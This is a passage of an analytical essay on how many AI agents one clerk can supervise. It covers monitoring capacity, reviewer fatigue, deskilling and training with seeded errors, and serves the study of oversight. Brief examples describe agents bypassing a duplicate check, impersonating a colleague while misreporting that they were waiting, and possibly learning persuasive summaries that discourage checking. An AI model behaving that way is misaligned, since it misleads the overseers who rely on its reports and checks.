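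The clerk compares every entry with its bill and finds no errors, because there are none yet. Three weeks later a supplier sends a second copy of an unpaid bill. The agent posts it again, and the new entry matches the new copy. The clerk could find the duplicate by searching the supplier's account, but has never needed to because the entry screen always blocked duplicates. The agent's log records in plain English that it used the import function, but the clerk would have to know that importing an invoice skips the duplicate check to see why this matters.

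The detection rate therefore depends on the mix of errors as well as on the clerk. If *v* is the share of errors that show in the finished work, and the clerk catches a share *d<sub>v</sub>* of those and *d<sub>h</sub>* of the hidden ones, then

detection rate = *v* × *d<sub>v</sub>* + (1 − *v*) × *d<sub>h</sub>*

If three in four errors are visible in the finished work, and a clerk catches 90% of those and none of the others, the clerk catches 67.5% of all errors. Even a clerk who caught every visible error would catch only 75%, and adding a second clerk with the same knowledge wouldn't raise that limit. The person who maintains the accounting system might catch some of the rest by checking the agent's log from time to time for changes in its behaviour.

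## How many agents one person can supervise

A clerk who can recognise an agent's mistakes still needs time to look for them, and each extra agent adds to the time needed. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise at once the fan-out. For an agent that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of review, their formula gives a fan-out of five. Waiting, switching between agents and the need for some slack reduce this to about three. But most of the evidence comes from drones, vehicles and programming. A clerk with 200 invoices a day may struggle to keep up with even one agent.

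### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work happens in the user's head and is hard to time.) One robot takes up this share of a person's time:

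attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is 1 divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent reconciles supplier accounts, working alone for 20 minutes on each before a clerk spends five minutes reviewing the result. The number of agents the clerk can supervise, or fan-out, is then 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. With five agents, the clerk finishes reviewing the fifth agent's work just as the first needs attention again. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface free people for other tasks, including supervising more robots.

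Interaction time is fairly easy to measure in an office, but neglect time isn't. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead use a robot's activity time, which is roughly how long it keeps working before it needs a new command. A firm could get that from an agent's log, but an agent that keeps working for 20 minutes may not have done good work the whole time. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that closes in quickly on its target while heading into a dead end.

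Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an office version of the dead end in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In the 95 failed runs the researchers analysed, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the median delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a 20-minute job, that would mean an error after about four minutes that stayed hidden for another 13.

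A language model did that analysis, and the researchers chose runs that had failed, so the figures can't show how often agents go wrong this way. But they are a good reason not to treat an agent's running time as its neglect time. Trust also affects the measurement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner. A complacent clerk will step in later, which makes the fan-out look higher even though the agent is no better.

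### Waiting and switching

The formula also assumes that the agents take turns perfectly, so that none of them finishes while the clerk is busy with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them in the military or training to be officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission after up to two hours of training. The drones waited while the participant worked out what to do, dealt with another drone, or failed to notice a problem. Failure to notice problems accounted for 63% of the measured waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

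Including waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The drop was smallest when the drones armed and fired automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. One kind of help, in which the software predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them, seems to have backfired because participants became so absorbed in fixing the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, though, and everyone had four drones, so the experiment didn't directly test how many drones a person could handle.

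Suppose the clerk needs a minute to catch up on an agent's work each time, so each interaction takes six minutes instead of five. The table shows results from a standard queueing model in which running times and interaction times vary randomly (exponentially) around averages of 20 and six minutes. The model assumes the clerk always notices when an agent has finished.

| Agents | Share of the clerk's time | Average wait for the clerk | Jobs reviewed per hour |
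|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | None | 2.3 |
| 2 | 44% | 1.4 minutes | 4.4 |
| 3 | 62% | 3.2 minutes | 6.2 |
| 4 | 76% | 5.7 minutes | 7.6 |
| 5 | 86% | 8.9 minutes | 8.6 |

With three agents, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives 20 ÷ (6 + 3.2) + 1 = 3.2, so the clerk can manage three. With four, the longer wait lowers the result to 2.7, so four are too many.

However, this formula counts the time an agent spends waiting as if it used up the person's time. That makes sense for drones, which may fly into danger while they wait, but an office agent that pauses for approval just finishes later. A firm that doesn't mind the delay could have the clerk supervise four or five agents, if the clerk could keep up that pace all day.

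### How busy is too busy

The clerk probably can't supervise five agents effectively. Dealing with them would take 86% of the clerk's time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Lee, Kolling and Lewis describe some of the evidence for this ceiling in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*. In a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain, people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In 1978, Schmidt used a queueing model of air traffic control and found that delays rose rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. Schmidt's result is a reason to leave some slack, but it doesn't show that people start making mistakes at that point.

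In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, errors rose steadily as participants got busier, with no sudden change. In the experiment, 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. Based on a line fitted to the results, students got about 28% of decisions wrong when they had been busy for a third of the time since their last break began, 33% at 70% busy, and 36% at 90%.

The students in that experiment worked in short bursts of one to four minutes, with breaks of 30 seconds or less, and were busy 90% of the time overall. The experiment can't show how someone who is busy for 90% of a full day compares with someone who is busy for 70% of it. The 70% ceiling is still a reasonable rule of thumb, but the difference between 69% and 71% is probably trivial.

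Under that ceiling, the clerk in the example can supervise at most three agents. Other work also counts towards the 70%. If telephone calls and email take up two hours of an eight-hour day, or 25%, the clerk has 45% left, enough for only two agents.

These calculations also assume that the agents do similar jobs independently. If one agent sets up the supplier records that another uses to make payments, the clerk has to understand how their work fits together, and a wrong account number may spread from job to job. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that new failures can emerge when agents interact. The formula would overestimate how many interacting agents the clerk could supervise.

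### More agents, shorter reviews

Fan-out does not measure the quality of the reviews. If the clerk cuts each five-minute review to one minute, the simple formula gives a fan-out of 21 instead of five. If the clerk approves everything in ten seconds, it gives 121. A firm that puts its staff's actual review times into the formula may therefore get a high fan-out only because they check so little.

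The next table shows what could happen if a firm kept adding agents and the clerk shortened the reviews to stay 70% busy. Each job still takes the agent 20 minutes, and the clerk still needs a minute to switch. The clerk spends seven hours a day on this work, one job in ten contains an error, and no agent has to wait. The detection rates are invented, but Panko reported that people who inspect spreadsheets faster find fewer errors.

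| Agents | Review time per job | Jobs a day | Share of errors caught | Errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 minutes | 48 | 60% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.3 minutes | 90 | 40% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 195 | 10% | 17.6 |

Going from three agents to ten quadruples the output but lets through about nine times as many errors. The extra 147 jobs come with about 16 extra missed errors, so the firm still gains if a missed error costs less than about nine times what a finished job is worth. The danger is that a manager can see the extra output immediately, while the missed errors may take months to surface.

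A company can also save the clerk's time by sending fewer cases for review. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, cite OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company whose AI customer-service agents follow rules about when to hand a case to a person. The company can adjust the thresholds for these handoffs when it is short of staff. This may be better than rushing every review, because the company, rather than whichever reviewer is busiest, decides which cases go unchecked.

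### What people manage in practice

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*. The estimates vary partly because most studies combine monitoring the machines with intervening to help them, and an intervention can take anything from a moment to several minutes. The researchers therefore had 24 people monitor between three and nine simulated vehicles without intervening. Coventry University puts the workable number at five. The simple formula also gives five for the clerk, but this is a coincidence, since monitoring a vehicle doesn't involve reviewing 20 minutes of its work.

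Programmers who run several agents often settle on about three. For *ParallelPilot*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 14 experienced colleagues, eight of whom usually ran three coding sessions at once. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took extra effort, and some had found an agent stuck waiting for them to answer a question they hadn't seen.

The researchers then gave 16 developers 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs, once with their usual kind of tools and once with added software for planning and monitoring. This software included a dashboard that showed which agents were working, finished or in need of help. At their busiest, participants ran an average of 2.3 agents at once without the added software and 3.3 with it, and they completed 63% more jobs per minute with it. They also found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them. Failing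 to notice this was the main cause of waiting in the drone experiment. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents.

The 3.3 figure doesn't show how many agents a developer can supervise well, because the participants didn't have to review the code and could start another agent without checking what the last one had done. The jobs also limited the number. Two of the six changed the same file and a third depended on a fourth, so only about four agents could sensibly work at once. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation, where adding machines stops helping because there is no more work to share out. The participants might have managed more agents on a bigger project, or fewer if they had needed to find errors.

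A better experiment would give people different numbers of agents and count the errors they caught. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for observing and steering groups of long-running agents. It lists live human steering, preferably of several agents, as a subject for future experiments.

Surveys of office workers can't establish how many agents one person can supervise. In March 2026, BCG published a survey of 1,488 US workers that covered fatigue, oversight and the number of AI tools they used. The data are self-reported and correlational, so they can't establish that supervising AI caused fatigue. People with heavy workloads might both use more AI and feel more exhausted. The number of tools is also a poor substitute for the number of agents. Someone with five AI tools may only ask each an occasional question, while a clerk with one agent may have 200 invoices to check.

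The 2026 Work AI Index covers the hours people spend supervising AI, which is closer to the problem a clerk faces. But a vendor commissioned it, and those hours don't show how many errors people found or how many agents they could have handled.

### When asking more often makes review worse

Agents also compete for a person's attention when they ask for approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how asking too often could make an agent less safe. Turan collected 125 actions a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or installing software, and judged that 83 needed a person's approval or should never happen. Automatic rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. A guard then sent every action above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer and allowed the rest.

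The reviewer gets tired. After *n* requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request. By the 65th, the reviewer catches only 20% of dangerous actions and stays at that level.

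When the guard sends this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. When it sends only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores, 42% get through. The guard then allows some dangerous actions without review, but the reviewer is less tired and catches more of the others. If the reviewer's capacity is 50, the best share to send rises to 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 39% when the guard sends everything.

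None of this comes from human data. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result follows from the assumption that each request beyond the reviewer's capacity makes the reviewer worse at reviewing. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, while a real one can recover during a break.

Evidence from real reviewers is mixed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands when these appeared after many harmless prompts, as Turan's model would predict. But baggage screeners did not get worse over an hour, and breast-screening readers improved as they went through a batch. A firm shouldn't assume that extra approval requests are harmless, because each one may leave less attention for the next, but the evidence is too mixed to conclude that the clerk should look at 64% of invoices.

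One agent's question to a manager can also delay another's. Wang, Liu and Wang model several agents that each lack a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. An agent can search old records, ask the manager, or work on other parts of the job. If it asks the manager something it could have found in the records, it may delay another agent whose question only the manager can answer. The researchers prove that no rule that considers each agent separately is always best.

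The paper's own rule estimates how much each pair of agents would delay each other. Compared with three simpler rules, it reduced a total penalty that included delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31%. The manager was again simulated and always answered correctly, so the model shows how agents might waste less of a person's time, but not whether the person would catch more errors.

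### Setting a limit for the clerk

For the clerk, the amount of work to check matters more than the number of agents. Checking one agent's 200 invoices takes 300 minutes, or 63% of an eight-hour day. Sorting out about ten false alarms brings the total to nearly 400 minutes, or 83%, which is over the 70% ceiling even with one agent and no other duties.

The clerk could get back under the ceiling by checking about 170 of the 200 invoices, or fewer if the clerk has other work. If the firm added a second agent of the same kind, it would need a second clerk, or the first clerk would have to check a much smaller share of the invoices.

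In general, a firm should find out how long a careful review takes and use that to decide how many agents to give a clerk. If it gives the clerk five agents and waits to see whether they cope, the clerk may cope by reading less. Once the agents are running, the firm can watch for a growing queue or shrinking review times. Either is a reason to pause some agents until the clerk catches up, especially if unreviewed work would otherwise go ahead.

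A person clearly can't properly review more work than they have time for. The 70% ceiling is less certain, because it comes mainly from military and air traffic tasks that differ from office work in many ways. The limit of three agents is based on invented times, so a firm should calculate its own.

More capable agents won't necessarily raise the limit, because an agent that works alone for longer may also produce more to review. If an agent works for two hours and its output takes an hour to check, the simple formula gives a fan-out of three, and the 70% ceiling reduces that to two. The clerk could supervise more than two of the 20-minute agents.

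## Loss of skill when the agent does the work

A clerk who has enough time to check invoices today may be worse at judging them in three years, because the agent now does the work that taught the clerk what a bad invoice looks like. The fifth premise is that this won't happen. It looks weakest for new staff, because the evidence that people fail to learn what a machine does for them is stronger than the evidence that experienced people forget it.

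### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about people who run automated industrial plants. It begins with designers who think of the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. From there, the argument goes roughly as follows:

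1. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has probably gone wrong with the plant.
2. Operators who only watch get out of practice. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often.
3. Operators build up this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons can't replace experience.
4. The first people to watch an automated plant used to run it by hand, and they rely on what they learned then. Later operators won't have that experience.
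5. Monitoring needs knowledge too, because a person can't spot wrong behaviour without knowing what the right behaviour is.
6. The better the automation, the less practice its operators get. The most successful systems may therefore need the most training.

Bainbridge also thought that checking a computer's decisions could be an "impossible task". If a firm installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the person checking it can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This is less of a problem with invoices, because the clerk can compare an amount with a bill however capable the agent is. The problem would be greater if the agent forecast which customers would pay late.

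The paper is mainly an argument and does not measure how fast skills fade. What it says about knowledge applies to an accounts department, though what it says about steady hands and split-second reactions hardly does. The parts about knowledge cover three problems that need different remedies.

A clerk can lose a skill, such as recording part-payments, or never learn it because the agent has handled every part-payment since the clerk's first day. A clerk can also keep the skill but lose track of the current case. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

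For example, a clerk who entered Monday's delivery notes by hand would know, when the bill arrived on Thursday, that the delivery was two boxes short. If the agent enters the notes, a bill for the full delivery looks fine to the clerk. Retraining wouldn't help, because the clerk still knows what to do about missing boxes, but the clerk could find the shortage by opening the delivery note.

### What airline pilots forgot

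In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The 16 pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had lost more of their ability to keep track of the flight. Without the navigation computer, seven pilots misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

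The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings for them. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often dealt with it badly. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Five never checked it against the other altimeters, which were working. A clerk might similarly sense that an amount is odd but no longer know where to look for the reason.

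Most of the clerk's skills are the kind that faded. A 1971 study that Casner and colleagues build on found the same division between skills that faded and skills that lasted in pilots who had not flown for four months. But the 2014 experiment tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so we can't tell from it how well these pilots navigated before they had the computer. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faults than pilots who didn't, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones.

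Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the skill as long as they follow what the computer is doing. If so, a clerk who checks an agent's work carefully might keep their skills too. But the researchers measured both mind-wandering and errors in the same session, so the pilots may have made mistakes because they were distracted at the time.

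### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes skill comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen, but was used only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after.

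The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They had almost 28 years of experience on average, so if they did lose skill, long experience did not prevent it.

This measure differs from the clerk's detection rate because nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find, and the later patients may have had fewer. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were also busier.

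Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients, a smaller share than they had found before without AI. A change in the patients could explain this, but the doctors may also have been searching less carefully in general. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most, found per examination hardly changed.

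A larger Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate was 36.3% after they stopped using it, which was no better than at the start after adjustment for differences between patients.

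Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline could be temporary. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

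A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish researchers, replying to letters about their study (printed with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. Their result justifies monitoring experienced clerks for loss of skill, but not assuming that they will be a fifth worse within three months.

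### The accounting firm that lost its software

The case closest to an invoice clerk's comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years it used a program that automated the accounts for fixed assets, which are things a business keeps for years, such as vehicles and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its life, but the figures in the accounts can differ from those on the tax forms, and a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. When the firm dropped the program to simplify its computer systems, its accountants had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it slowly on the job.

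Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstructed what happened from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. They conclude that relying on the program made the staff and the firm complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what the program was doing, did less to maintain their skills, and assessed its output less carefully. As their skills faded, they needed the program more. Because the work kept getting done, workers and managers did not necessarily notice the loss.

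This study is good evidence that office workers can lose a skill without anybody realising, but weak evidence about how often that happens. The researchers found the problem by chance, when three experienced accountants mentioned it in interviews about automation, and then investigated further. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after, so the study depends on what people remembered. Some of the accountants' trouble may also have come from learning the replacement software.

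According to an account from Aalto University, staff could no longer perform "core accounting tasks", but the paper describes only one difficult process. The lost skill was also in doing the work, and an accountant who has forgotten how to calculate a figure might still recognise a wrong one. But the researchers also found that people had become less careful about assessing the program's output, and assessing it is the clerk's main job.

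### Learning with AI help

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with a randomised experiment. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

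The group with AI scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If clerks learn the same way, an agent that makes few errors would leave a new clerk with little experience of the errors the firm wants the clerk to catch.

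Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. The four who left all the coding to it scored an average of 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%, almost as well as the people without AI. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. But these groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been more interested or more able to begin with.

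The experiment took about an hour, and nobody tested the participants again later. They used a chat assistant and were told to finish as fast as they could. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people would not even have to think about what to ask. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help made people worse at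 working alone afterwards, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Two studies that Shen and Tamkin cite involve more ordinary office work. Wu and colleagues found that AI helped people write documents such as performance reviews and welcome emails, but didn't improve their performance on later tasks without it. Wiles and colleagues found that non-technical consultants could do data science tasks with AI, but not once it was taken away. Neither finding means that anyone lost skill, but a firm that sees a new clerk produce good work with an agent can't conclude that the clerk has learned to do the work, or to judge it.

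### Whether oversight itself wears people down

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi make a stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents gradually reduces the attention, judgement and knowledge people need to supervise them.

The evidence cited for loss of skill is real but indirect. It includes research on deskilling and critical thinking, brain recordings of people writing essays with AI, and developers' accounts of feeling distant from the code they review. Much of it concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people whose job was to supervise an agent. Brain recordings made while people use AI also can't show whether those people could still write a good essay without it.

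Mitchell and colleagues infer that agents will have the same effects as earlier automation, which is reasonable, since an agent takes over even more of the work. They also infer that supervising causes the loss of skill. But a clerk who no longer enters invoices and instead opens every bill to check it is still thinking about the invoices, unlike a clerk who approves everything unread. The evidence fits disengagement as the cause of the loss at least as well as it fits supervision.

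Mitchell and colleagues' most worrying suggestion is a potential feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. They don't show that this has happened.

They also answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Those are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that lost skill is permanent, and the Norwegian trial offers some hope that it isn't.

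### Skills worth losing

Some skills stop being useful, and keeping them up would waste time. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand in a car with an automatic gearbox. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may practise spotting growths less because they pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if people lose abilities they still need when the AI is absent or wrong.

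This is a sensible distinction, though the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else. The clerk can probably do without typing quickly and remembering account numbers, but still needs to know when a repair counts as an improvement in order to notice that the agent has used the wrong account. The ability to correct an entry by hand is also worth keeping, unless somebody else in the office can do it.

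Predicting which knowledge the clerk will need is harder. Someone who has entered thousands of bills may notice a jump in a supplier's invoice numbers but never have thought of this as a skill. A firm that lists the skills it wants to preserve could easily leave that one out.

### Whether checking is practice

Checking invoices might keep the clerk's skill alive, since comparing a bill with an entry uses much of the same knowledge as making the entry. Bainbridge makes a similar point about plants, where operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience during normal work. But she also warns that people who have to keep a log "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A clerk who ticks a box beside each invoice may also learn little from doing it.

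Clerks also get less practice at recognising errors when the agent makes fewer of them. The agent handles about 50,000 invoices in a working year, so it makes 1,000 errors at an error rate of 2%, but only 50 at 0.1%. Suppose one error in 20 is a credit note entered as a bill, and a new clerk needs to see five examples to learn to recognise the mistake. Five examples would turn up in about five weeks at the 2% rate, but would take two years at 0.1%.

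Even that assumes somebody points out each example. A clerk who doesn't yet know what the mistake looks like will approve it and learn nothing, or may learn that such entries are normal. If the agent rarely errs, new clerks would need to learn about errors some other way.

### Two clerks

Suppose two clerks supervise the same agent. The veteran processed invoices by hand for ten years before the agent arrived, and the newcomer joined the firm afterwards. The table gives a rough guess at what each would know after three years with the agent.

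| | The veteran | The newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules, such as the usual tax codes | Still knows them, because they come up every day | Has probably learned them by checking |
| Rare cases, such as a disputed part-payment | Has handled them but may have forgotten the details | May never have worked through one |
| Suppliers' habits | Knows the older suppliers well | Knows only what shows in the entries and bills |
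| This week's deliveries and disputes | Has to look them up | Has to look them up, and may not know where |
| Correcting an entry by hand | Rusty | May never have done it |

The veteran will probably remain a good supervisor for some time, but their knowledge can go out of date even if they forget nothing. If a fifth of the firm's suppliers change each year, then after three years the veteran will have entered bills for only about half of them, and will be in much the same position as the newcomer with the rest.

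The newcomer's one advantage is being able to ask the agent questions. A clerk who asks why a bill has a particular tax code, and then looks up the rule, may learn faster than the veteran did, but one who accepts the agent's explanation without checking it may also learn the agent's mistakes. Either way, the newcomer would benefit from entering some invoices without the agent.

The firm may not notice the difference between the two clerks until the veteran leaves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the veteran catches 80% of errors, the newcomer catches 40%, and each checks half of the invoices. Together they catch 60%. If a second newcomer replaces the veteran, the rate falls to 40%, even though the agent and the procedure are the same. A firm that tests supervision with its most experienced staff will therefore get better results than it can expect later, so it should measure its newer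 clerks separately.

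## Training people to supervise agents

A clerk who has never processed invoices by hand needs some other way to learn what a wrong one looks like. Training could teach this, but a course can also leave people knowing more about AI, or feeling more confident, without helping them catch more errors. In the Python experiment, for example, participants were confident about most of the programs in which they had missed a silent error. To find out whether training works, a firm has to give trainees work that contains known errors and count how many they catch.

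### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half then trained with an aid that made no mistakes. For the other half, the aid missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

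In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The first group had apparently learned the same lesson from one failure on the job, but it is safer to learn it in training, where a missed fault does no harm.

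The aid's last failure was a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Those who had seen the aid miss faults in training did no better than the others. They had learned to look for faults when the aid reported none, but not to check its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment with the opposite pattern, in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing.

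An invoice agent can miss an alarm, for example by leaving a suspicious bill off its list of odd cases, or make a wrong diagnosis, for example by entering the wrong tax code. A clerk who has practised spotting only one kind of failure will probably still miss the other, so training should include every kind the firm knows about.

Seeing one wrong diagnosis can also stop people from accepting another. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested 88 engineering students with a similar simulation and warning. For half of them, the aid made a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error accepted it (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20%).

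The students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. This counts against the tentative finding from the Python experiment that people relax after a single correct task. However, the longest sessions lasted about two hours, and the clerk would need to keep checking for months.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since a few students still accepted the wrong diagnosis. A fall from 20% to 4.5% would still be very useful to a firm, although the estimate is based on only 11 mistakes.

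Training people to open the right documents may not be enough. Of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. When Reichenbach and colleagues asked these five what they had seen, four could not report it correctly. A clerk could likewise open every bill out of habit without taking in the amount, so a trainer should ask what the amount was as well as whether the clerk opened the bill.

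### False bombs in real luggage

After a training session ends, a firm can keep showing people failures by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work they check. These can test or train the person checking. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport security, to Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

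Airports now do this on a large scale with threat image projection, which adds prerecorded images of threats to X-rays of passengers' bags, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper on how well the technology measures screeners' performance. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), screeners get a message when they find a projected threat, when they take too long to find it, and when they raise an alarm although the system has not projected anything.

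This should help by making targets more common, which counters the prevalence effect, and by giving screeners feedback that they would otherwise almost never get. Laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues supports combining the two, although the combination raised false alarms as well as detections.

It is harder to show that false threats make screeners better at finding real ones, because real ones are so rare. A screener's score also comes only from the projected images, so a higher score may mean the screener has become better at finding threats in general or only at spotting the projected ones.

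The evidence that gains can last comes mostly from computer-based training away from the checkpoint. Programs such as X-Ray Tutor get harder as the screener improves, and Schwaninger and Wales found that screeners who trained this way performed better a year later. But screeners do this training routinely, so the result doesn't show how long the gains would last if training stopped. Airports also keep inserting fake threats into X-ray images, and a firm should probably keep seeding errors for as long as it relies on the clerk to catch the agent's mistakes.

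### Courses about AI

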